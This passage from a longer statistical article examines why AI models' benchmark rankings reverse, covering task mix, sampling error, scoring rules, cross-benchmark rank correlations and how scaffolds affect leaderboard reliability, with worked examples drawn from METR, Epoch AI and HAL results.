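The last three models are in opposite order on the two suites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) would overtake its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if RE-Bench had more than 63% of the weight. o3 leads on both suites, so no mix of them could put it behind another model. Its RE-Bench rate here is about twice the 19% in the Stanford table, for unclear reasons, but it is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both sets of results. The reversal among the last three models depends on differences of 3 to 7 percentage points across seven tasks, which could easily be luck.

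### Where training similarity comes in

Suppose that 0.15 of B's software score came from training on similar tasks. Without that training, B would score 0.40 on both kinds of task, and therefore on every mix. A's score would still be 0.40 + 0.20*w*, so A would lead whenever *w* is above zero. If training had added only 0.10, removing it would move the crossing point from 43% to 20%.

The mix of tasks and training similarity can therefore both help explain a ranking. Training on similar tasks can make a model's strengths uneven, and the mix then determines how much that unevenness affects the score. If a different mix would reverse a ranking, training could have caused the uneven strengths, but so could a scaffold that suits one model or a developer's decision to avoid a sensitive subject.

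Subtracting the 0.15 also isn't always right, because if B learned a general skill from those tasks, a user with similar work gets the full benefit. The lower figure is the relevant one for predicting how B would do on unfamiliar software tasks.

### Sampling error with few tasks

METR could have written other tasks that were just as suitable as the ones it chose, and the models' scores on them would have been somewhat different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has seen. The measured gap between two models is then an estimate of the gap in that population. Its standard error, or typical size of error, is

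SE = *σ*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of tasks and *σ* is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two models.

A reasonable assumption is *σ* = 0.35, with luck between runs already averaged out. Success rates on individual tasks are often close to 0 or 1, which gives each model a standard deviation of perhaps 0.48 across tasks. Kwa and colleagues' average correlation of 0.73 between models then implies a *σ* of 0.48 × √(2 × 0.27), or about 0.35.

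The standard error is then about 0.16 on 5 tasks and 0.025 on 189 independent ones. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap only if the gap is at least about twice its standard error, or about 0.31 on five tasks. In April 2025, strong models averaged only about 0.2 or 0.3 on METR's five-environment chart, so hardly any gap between them could have been that large. Low scores leave less room for differences, so the real *σ* was probably smaller. With a *σ* of 0.2, the required gap would still be 0.18.

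Even these margins are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formulas make error bars much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. One reason is that testers don't know *σ* and have to estimate it from the same few tasks. The textbook correction for five tasks widens the margin from 0.31 to 0.43.

#### Why both models should attempt the same tasks

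The calculation above compares the models task by task on the same set of tasks. If each model had faced its own random set, *σ* would be about 0.68 instead of 0.35, because one model might have drawn easier tasks.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 blog post, objects that METR's confidence intervals overlap even for models with obviously different abilities. Much of that overlap comes from luck that the models share, as with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

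Even when two models are tested on the same tasks, those tasks may happen to suit one model better. When Kwa and colleagues allowed for task length and each model's overall ability, the correlation between models' results fell to 0.38. The RE-Bench environments all have the same official length, so less of the luck in the choice of tasks is likely to cancel out when models are compared on them than on the suite as a whole.

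#### Task families

HCAST's 189 tasks are not independent, since they belong to 78 families. The standard correction is to multiply the variance by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tasks in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. HCAST has an average of 2.4 tasks per family. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1.71, and the standard error rises by the square root of that, from 0.025 to about 0.033. In effect, the 189 tasks are worth about 110 independent ones.

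The value of 0.5 for *ρ* is a guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured correlations from 0.037, for coding tasks from the same repository, to 0.74, for maths problems built from the same template. That range would put HCAST's standard error between 0.026 and 0.036. Very uneven family sizes would raise it further. If their standard deviation equalled their average, a *ρ* of 0.5 would give a standard error of 0.044, still far below the 0.16 for five tasks.

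The choice of task families affects a score much more when a benchmark has only a few of them. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

Qiu also used MATH-500, a maths benchmark, to separate the effect of the mix from other sampling error. In one design, each sample took all the problems from 12 of 35 groups defined by subject and difficulty, so the mix changed from sample to sample. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals then contained the score for the full pool only 58% of the time. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, the intervals contained it 99% of the time, so most of the extra error in this case came from changes in the mix.

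#### Why more runs don't solve the problem

Running the same five tasks again reduces a different error. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (*V*(tasks) + *V*(runs)/*K*) / *n*

Here *V*(tasks) measures how much a model's true success rate varies from task to task, *V*(runs) measures how much a single run's result varies by chance, and *K* is the number of runs per task. More runs reduce only the error from this chance variation. If the five tasks happen to favour model A, a thousand runs of each will measure A's advantage on those five precisely but provide no information about other tasks.

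In Miller's example, tasks are pass/fail and a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *V*(tasks) is 1/12 and *V*(runs) is 1/6. On five tasks, the standard error of one model's score would be:

- 0.22 with one run per task
- 0.15 with six runs per task
- 0.13 with unlimited runs per task

Running five tasks six times each takes 30 runs. If testers instead ran 30 different tasks once each, the standard error would be 0.09, lower than any number of runs on the original five could achieve.

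Repeated runs can still reduce the error a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between runs usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions does. On MATH-500, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from random variation in a single run. Similar models probably fail many of the same questions, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when they are compared.

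Wang's result probably doesn't justify relying on the five-task comparison, because METR had already done many runs. In its reward-hacking data, o3 has 21 to 28 runs on each of three environments. If the error from a single run is twice the error from the choice of tasks, averaging 24 runs reduces the run error to about 40% of the task error, so the choice of tasks becomes the larger problem.

#### Testing whether two benchmarks really disagree

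Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how to read conflicting results. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Benchmark | Galleon's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | +2.5 (0.7) |
| HumanEval (coding) | −3.1 (2.1) |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | −2.7 (1.7) |

Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only Galleon's lead is large compared with its error, so counting wins is misleading.

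We can test whether the models' relative strength differs between benchmarks by subtracting one lead from the other. Galleon's lead is 5.2 points larger on MATH than on MGSM, with a standard error of about 1.8. This is good evidence that the gap between the models differs between the two benchmarks, even though it is uncertain whether Dreadnought is really ahead on MGSM.

The same subtraction applies to RE-Bench and HCAST. The lead has a standard error of 0.16 on five RE-Bench tasks and 0.033 on HCAST, so the difference between the two leads has a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.033²), or about 0.16. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, so adding more HCAST tasks would hardly help show whether the suites disagree.

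### How the mix affects a time horizon

The effect of the task mix is harder to see in a time horizon, which comes from a fitted curve. HCAST has tasks of almost every length, so it determines most of the curve, while RE-Bench directly affects the curve only at a task length of eight hours.

METR's enlarged suite has 157 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and 5 RE-Bench environments, grouped into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. If each RE-Bench environment is its own family, METR's family weights give the five together roughly 4% to 6% of the total weight. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that removing the family weights changed time horizons by less than 10%.

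Tasks with a small share of the weight can still have a large effect. Each task shifts the fitted curve in proportion to the difference between the model's actual result and the predicted one. For a model with a horizon of ten minutes, the curve already predicts failure on eight-hour tasks, so failing all of RE-Bench changes almost nothing. For a model with a horizon of many hours, success at that length is uncertain and there are few other tasks as long, so its RE-Bench results can shift the curve much more.

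When METR removed the public tasks, which include all of RE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes this to the model's very high RE-Bench scores. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one environment where Opus 4.5 had always failed, and did much better on three others. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. So HCAST determined most of the curve for the models of early 2025, but this is much less true of models near the top of the suite.

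#### When subject and length overlap

The mix of subjects at each task length also matters. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered its fitted horizon to about an hour.

The post's author counted only six tasks in the longer group, most of them cybersecurity contests, and speculated that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity. Whether or not that is right, if most tasks of a certain length are about one subject, a model that is weak in that subject will appear weak at tasks of that length.

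#### How failing easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

METR also tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improvement reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. For a very strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. In principle, a model could therefore rank above another that did strictly better on every task, though METR found a substantial effect only for Opus 4.6.

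*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on the 82 shortest tasks adds almost no information about its horizon. METR's test suggests that the few failures on easy tasks strongly affect the horizon estimate, even though they are weak evidence of how the model handles long tasks.

#### What happened when METR changed the suite

In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of GPT-4 1106, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs.

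The horizons changed, but the seven models for which METR lists both an old and a new horizon stayed in the same order. The smallest lead nearly disappeared. GPT-4 1106's horizon was 57% longer than the original GPT-4's on the old suite but only 3% longer on the new one.

### Pass marks and partial credit

The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking, as it may have done for o3 on RE-Bench. Suppose model A scores 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 in four runs of a task, and model B scores 0.10, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.95.

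| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (partial credit) | 0.65 | 0.59 | A |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 100% | 50% | A |
| Pass mark of 0.64 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Pass mark of 0.8 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Best of four runs | 0.75 | 0.95 | B |

A is consistent and B is erratic, so a low pass mark favours A, while a high pass mark or a best-of-k rule favours B. The pass marks of 0.64 and 0.8 are close to ones METR has used.

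Pass marks work much like task weights. A run that scores 0.70 would pass at 70% of the possible pass marks between 0 and 1, so a model's average score equals its average pass rate over all those marks. Partial credit therefore weights every mark equally, while a pass/fail rule puts all the weight on one. As with task weights, moving the pass mark can change which model leads only if each model has the higher pass rate at some mark.

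When Kwa and colleagues allowed partial credit in the time-horizon calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon roughly doubled to nearly two hours. They think this method gets more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates recent models' horizons, because averaging 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time. Long tasks are also more likely to have continuous scores, so partial credit raises scores mainly on those tasks, and models that often get halfway through them gain the most.

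### What it takes to say that a model lacks a capability

A claim such as "this model is weak at research engineering" needs a target distribution, meaning the tasks it covers and how much each kind counts. Without one, either model in the first example could count as the weaker one. A company that spends 10% of its time on research should choose B. Someone who wants to know how soon AI could take over research should set *w* to 1, which puts A ahead.

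How much we can learn from five tasks also depends on the target. With *σ* still at 0.35, the error from the choice of tasks differs greatly among three possible targets.

| What the claim is about | Standard error from the choice of tasks |
|---|---|
| The five environments themselves | 0 |
| All seven RE-Bench environments | 0.08 |
| Research-engineering tasks in general | 0.16 |

The middle figure is smaller because the sample included five of the seven tasks, leaving out only two. The figure includes a factor of √(1 − 5/7) to account for this, which is valid only if METR picked the five at random, and it may not have done so. Qiu found that leaving out this sort of correction made predictions of sampling error wrong by 13% to 35%.

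These standard errors reflect only the chance variation in drawing tasks from the population that the benchmark's builders had in mind, not the differences between that population and the target. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are heavily skewed towards software engineering and machine learning, and they expect time horizons to differ in fields such as law or computational biology. Adding a thousand HCAST tasks would make the HCAST score more precise but would barely reduce the uncertainty about a model's ability to do legal work.

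## How far benchmarks agree on which model is better

A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others, though a different mix of tasks can reverse the ranking. This agreement is a good reason not to make much of any single gap, but a weaker one when the two models are close rivals, because much of it comes from comparing new models with old ones.

### Rank correlations between benchmarks

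Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, measured how closely 17 benchmarks agree in ranking models (it gives the number as 15 elsewhere in the same analysis). It used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

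These values are easier to judge as a share of model pairs. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of *ρ* put this share of all pairs of models in the same order:

*P* = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* = 2 sin(π*ρ*/6)

That gives agreement of 77% for the overall median, 80% within a category and 75% across categories. Switching to a benchmark on a different subject therefore raises the share of reversals only from about one in five to one in four.

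METR's time horizons and RE-Bench pass rates agree better than that, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across ten models from 2025. o3's poor result on the April 2025 chart was therefore unusual for these two measures.

The correlation between two benchmarks can be very unreliable when few models have been tested on both. Epoch required only five models in common, and an ordinary correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. The median over a hundred or more pairs is much steadier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between two of its measures across 7 models. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 once the sample grew to 18 models.

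### Models of the same generation

Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations it reports. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Epoch says the wide range helps explain the high correlations for benchmarks on which current models' scores differ, such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems.

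The effect can be large. Suppose two benchmarks test the same five old models and five new ones. Every new model beats every old one on both benchmarks, but the rankings within each group are unrelated. The rank correlation across all ten models would still average 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median of 0.73. That median alone is therefore not evidence that benchmarks agree about models of the same age.

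Other evidence suggests that benchmarks do agree, though less strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.82, and it fell to 0.71 after he removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark's scores. So models that were ahead of their time on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others.

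Removing the trend over time still leaves differences in size, since companies release small, cheap models alongside their flagships. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, looked at size instead. Across 19 sets of reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. By the formula above, two of these sets would disagree about which model was better for its size in about a third of model pairs. Neither study removed both influences, so agreement among models of the same age and size could be lower still.

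Krakauer also calculated correlations separately for three successive periods, using four benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 |

He suggests that models became more specialised when companies began to train them to reason at length before answering, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. The benchmarks were also getting old, and differences between leading models are largely noise when their scores are near a benchmark's ceiling.

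Noise lowers correlations just as a wide range of dates raises them. If a share *R*₁ of the variance in one benchmark's scores is real and a share *R*₂ in the other's, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

If real differences between models account for 80% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.72. Real differences between closely matched models are small, so noise makes up more of the variance, and two benchmarks can seem to disagree even when they measure the same ability.

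Both problems affect a recent comparison of current models. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, has a rank correlation of 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions about images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond (science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro but fifth on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B came first on GPQA Diamond and sixth on MMMU-Pro. These changes are sizeable, but the comparison used only 150 questions from GPQA Diamond and 250 each from MMMU-Pro and ChartQA-Pro. On 150 questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could easily move a model several places when scores are close.

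Benchmarks can agree much more closely when their tasks are similar. Across 12 models, AgentVQA's spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks, whose tasks are dissimilar, and concluded that general benchmarks are a poor guide to agent performance. That may be true of the models in its sample, but correlations can easily be negative when only a few models of similar strength are compared, as the safety audit found. Epoch's broader comparison is better evidence of how benchmarks relate in general.

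### One scale for all benchmarks

Because benchmarks mostly agree, Epoch combines them into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They fitted the following formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks:

score = logistic(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. METR uses the same logistic function for time horizons.

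If *α* is positive, a model with a higher *C* should get a higher score on every benchmark. The formula therefore doesn't allow for reversals, and any in the data count as error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. The formula fits fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

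On this scale, o3 has a capability of 2.51, o4-mini 2.47 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet equals roughly six months of progress. The three models rank in the same order on HCAST, so of METR's two April 2025 results, only the low RE-Bench average needs explaining.

Some of the formula's prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

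### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. This technique builds a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then adds more weighted sums, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until no variation remains. Each weighted sum is called a component.

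The largest component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it had fairly similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that does well on any of them gets a higher value on this component. Epoch calls the component general capability.

The next component had positive weights on agent benchmarks and negative ones on vision and maths.

| Benchmark | Weight |
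|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is why Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. GPT-5's low value means that, relative to its high general capability, it was better at vision and maths than at agent tasks, not that it was bad at agent tasks.

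Epoch compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce, and the Claude component was only borderline significant. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap with an average based on the five most similar cases, which could have strengthened or weakened the pattern. Still, the formula's errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench fit the pattern.

The general component shows that models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on many others, but it doesn't show why. In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task, so a company that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component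 as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

This component does little to explain o3's results. HCAST and RE-Bench both consist largely of coding tasks for agents, so a general strength in agent tasks should help a model on both.

### Whether more dimensions improve prediction

Adding dimensions to a statistical model nearly always improves its fit to the data used to build it, so a fairer test is to hide some scores and predict them from the rest.

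Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a small number of underlying dimensions to predict models' benchmark scores. They had published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available. The prediction error was lowest with two dimensions and rose when they added more. The first dimension tracked general capability. The second had coding and long documents at one end, and agentic search and competition maths at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above the much newer GPT-5.5 on this second dimension.

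This pattern differs slightly from Epoch's, which had agent tasks and maths at opposite ends. The smaller dimension evidently depends on which benchmarks an analysis includes. The benchmarks' dates may matter too, because the coding end includes older benchmarks, while the maths end includes contests from 2026.

With two dimensions, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points, and the predicted scores ordered 92% of model pairs correctly. The 92% figure allows a margin of five points, however, and the best models are often closer together than that. The method can predict roughly how well a model will do on a new benchmark, but it is much less useful for predicting whether two closely matched models will switch order.

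*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. It used AUC to measure how well each structure predicted hidden results. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

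| Structure | AUC |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
| A general ability and a separate one for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, with correlations between them | 0.73 |

Extra dimensions improved prediction here, but mainly for more questions from the same benchmarks. If an ability is specific to one benchmark and unrelated to the others, only results on that benchmark can reveal it. For example, a model's HCAST results would not help estimate an ability specific to RE-Bench, and RE-Bench itself has only seven environments to estimate it from.

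Ranking the models by general ability also gave much the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general ability. So even a high correlation across thousands of models can leave the order at the top very uncertain.

Kearns compared two ways of describing models with five dimensions each. One used principal components, and the other also took model size and measurement error into account. The second had a lower average error on hidden sets of tasks (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Both did much better than a prediction from size alone, which had an error of 3.56. Together, these studies provide reasonable evidence for one dimension beyond general capability, but the evidence for further dimensions that carry over to new benchmarks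 is weak.

### Weak domains and changes of rank

Models can all score lower in one domain than in another without changing rank. Suppose models A and B score 70% and 60% on coding. If they score 30% and 20% on computer use, both are weaker there, but A still leads. If they instead score 20% and 30%, B leads and the ranking reverses.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a general weakness in computer use, where an agent has to operate websites or desktop programs. It estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and coding, but their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the typical horizon elsewhere was 100 minutes, that is about two minutes or less, so the longest horizons could be over 100 times the shortest.

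The computer-use figure is a rough estimate. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds on tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, and that the best systems at the time succeeded on just over 40% of them. METR had no breakdown of OSWorld scores by task length, so it assumed that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, the average in its own suite. On that assumption, a 40% success rate would give a horizon of about 70 seconds if every task took 112 seconds.

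Computer use is no longer the weak spot it was in early 2025, at least on short tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. Under the same assumptions as before, 86% would give a horizon of about 15 minutes. But METR warns that its method is unreliable for horizons so far from a benchmark's typical task length, and two-minute tasks can't show whether an agent could manage two hours of computer work.

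None of this shows whether any two models changed places. A model's score on a benchmark can be split into parts:

score = average + model's overall strength + benchmark's ease + interaction + noise

A benchmark's ease is the same for every model, so it can't change their order. Hardy and colleagues found that it accounted for 43% of the variance in the scores they studied. Reversals in the order come from noise and from the model-by-task interaction, which is the part of a score that comes from a particular model being unusually good or bad at particular tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides agent leaderboard scores into similar parts.

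METR's suites, HCAST and RE-Bench, show both effects. In the success rates that Kwa and colleagues reported, all five models did worse on RE-Bench than on HCAST, which makes RE-Bench the harder suite. But the size of the drop varied. It was 25 percentage points for o3, 35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and 54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's larger drop, whether from an interaction between model and suite or from noise, put it behind the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on RE-Bench.

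Correlations measure how common such reversals are, but not what causes them. A rank correlation of 0.7 could come from two noisy measures of the same ability, two accurate measures of different abilities, or differences in training or scaffolds. Epoch suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether the scores still correlate with general capability. But it acknowledges that outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

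## What changes when the tasks or the scaffold change

Researchers can find out why rankings differ by keeping the models the same and changing one part of the evaluation at a time. Running every model on every task with every scaffold would be very expensive, but they can use the many partial comparisons on public leaderboards to estimate how much each part matters.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* does this with 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a research group at Princeton maintains. The runs cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, with tasks as different as rebooking an airline customer's flight and reproducing the results of a scientific paper. The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two models.

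### Separating the sources of variation

The study uses generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. An agent may succeed at a task because the model is strong, the task is easy or the scaffold is good. It may also succeed because the model suits that particular benchmark, task or scaffold.

When every model gets the same tasks and scaffolds, only general strength, these interactions and luck can affect the ranking. Ranking reliability is the share of the observed differences between models that should persist under new tasks, benchmarks or scaffolds.

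Suppose testers use *b* benchmarks with *t* tasks each, and run every model on every task with each of *s* scaffolds. Then

reliability = *V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂/*b* + *V*₃/*s* + *V*₄/(*bs*) + *V*₅/(*bt*) + *V*₆/(*bts*))

Each *V* is the variance from one source. Squaring the standard deviations that the study estimated for HAL gives these values:

| | Source of differences between models | Variance |
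|---|---|---|
| *V*₁ | General strength | 0.61 |
| *V*₂ | Suiting a particular benchmark | 0.27 |
| *V*₃ | Suiting a particular scaffold | 0.13 |
| *V*₄ | Suiting a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark | 0.30 |
| *V*₅ | Suiting a particular task | 0.77 |
| *V*₆ | Everything else, including luck in a single run | 3.29 |

The variances are on a log-odds scale, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The logistic function fixes the last value at π²/3, so the study did not have to estimate it.

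With one benchmark and one scaffold, the formula becomes

reliability = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.70 + 4.06/*t*)

Adding tasks shrinks only the 4.06/*t* term. The 0.70, which is the sum of *V*₂, *V*₃ and *V*₄, stays the same because every new task comes from the same benchmark and runs on the same scaffold. The reliability therefore can't exceed 0.47, however many tasks the testers add.

The same values show what other designs would achieve.

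| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 20 | 0.40 |
| 99 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 99 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 99 tasks from nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 99 | 0.72 |
| 198 tasks from nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 198 | 0.74 |
| 99 tasks from nine benchmarks, two scaffolds | 198 | 0.82 |

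Spreading 99 tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one gains 0.27 without adding runs, while going from 99 tasks to 1,000 on a single benchmark gains almost nothing. Once the tasks are spread out, using another 99 runs on a second scaffold helps more than adding 99 tasks.

The study's own projection is similar. With the same total number of tasks, reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the lasting differences. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π, which rises from 73% to 83%.

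Spreading the tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. According to the study, running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

### Ranking models and ranking model-scaffold pairs

Reliability also depends on what the testers want to rank. A scaffold that suits a particular model should count in that model's favor when someone is choosing a finished product, because they are ranking model-scaffold pairs, but it is a source of error when someone wants to rank the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculates the reliability of both kinds of ranking separately for each benchmark.

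| Benchmark | Tasks | Model-scaffold pairs | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
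| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All nine benchmarks reliably rank combinations of model and scaffold, but they vary widely in how well they rank models alone. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.15 for ranking models puts about 63% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. With a reliability of 0.84, it puts 87% in the right order.

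The number of tasks has little to do with a benchmark's reliability for models. Online-Mind2Web has the lowest reliability with 300 tasks, while CORE-Bench Hard has the highest with only 45. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

An invented example shows how a benchmark can rank pairs well and models badly.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
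|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 52% | 50% | 51% |

With enough tasks, testers could measure all four scores precisely, and the four model-scaffold pairs would rank in nearly the same order on a new set of similar tasks. But model A leads with scaffold X, and model B leads with scaffold Y. B's average is one point higher, and a third scaffold could easily reverse that.

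Testers could also reasonably compare models by running each one in the scaffold that suits it best, which would put A ahead by 60% to 52%. METR's procedure comes closest to this, because its staff choose a scaffold for each model. METR lists Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, among the options. The low reliabilities in the table are for rankings that average over scaffolds, so they don't apply directly to METR's rankings. But a ranking by best scaffold depends on how hard the testers looked for a good scaffold for each model.

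### How much a scaffold can change

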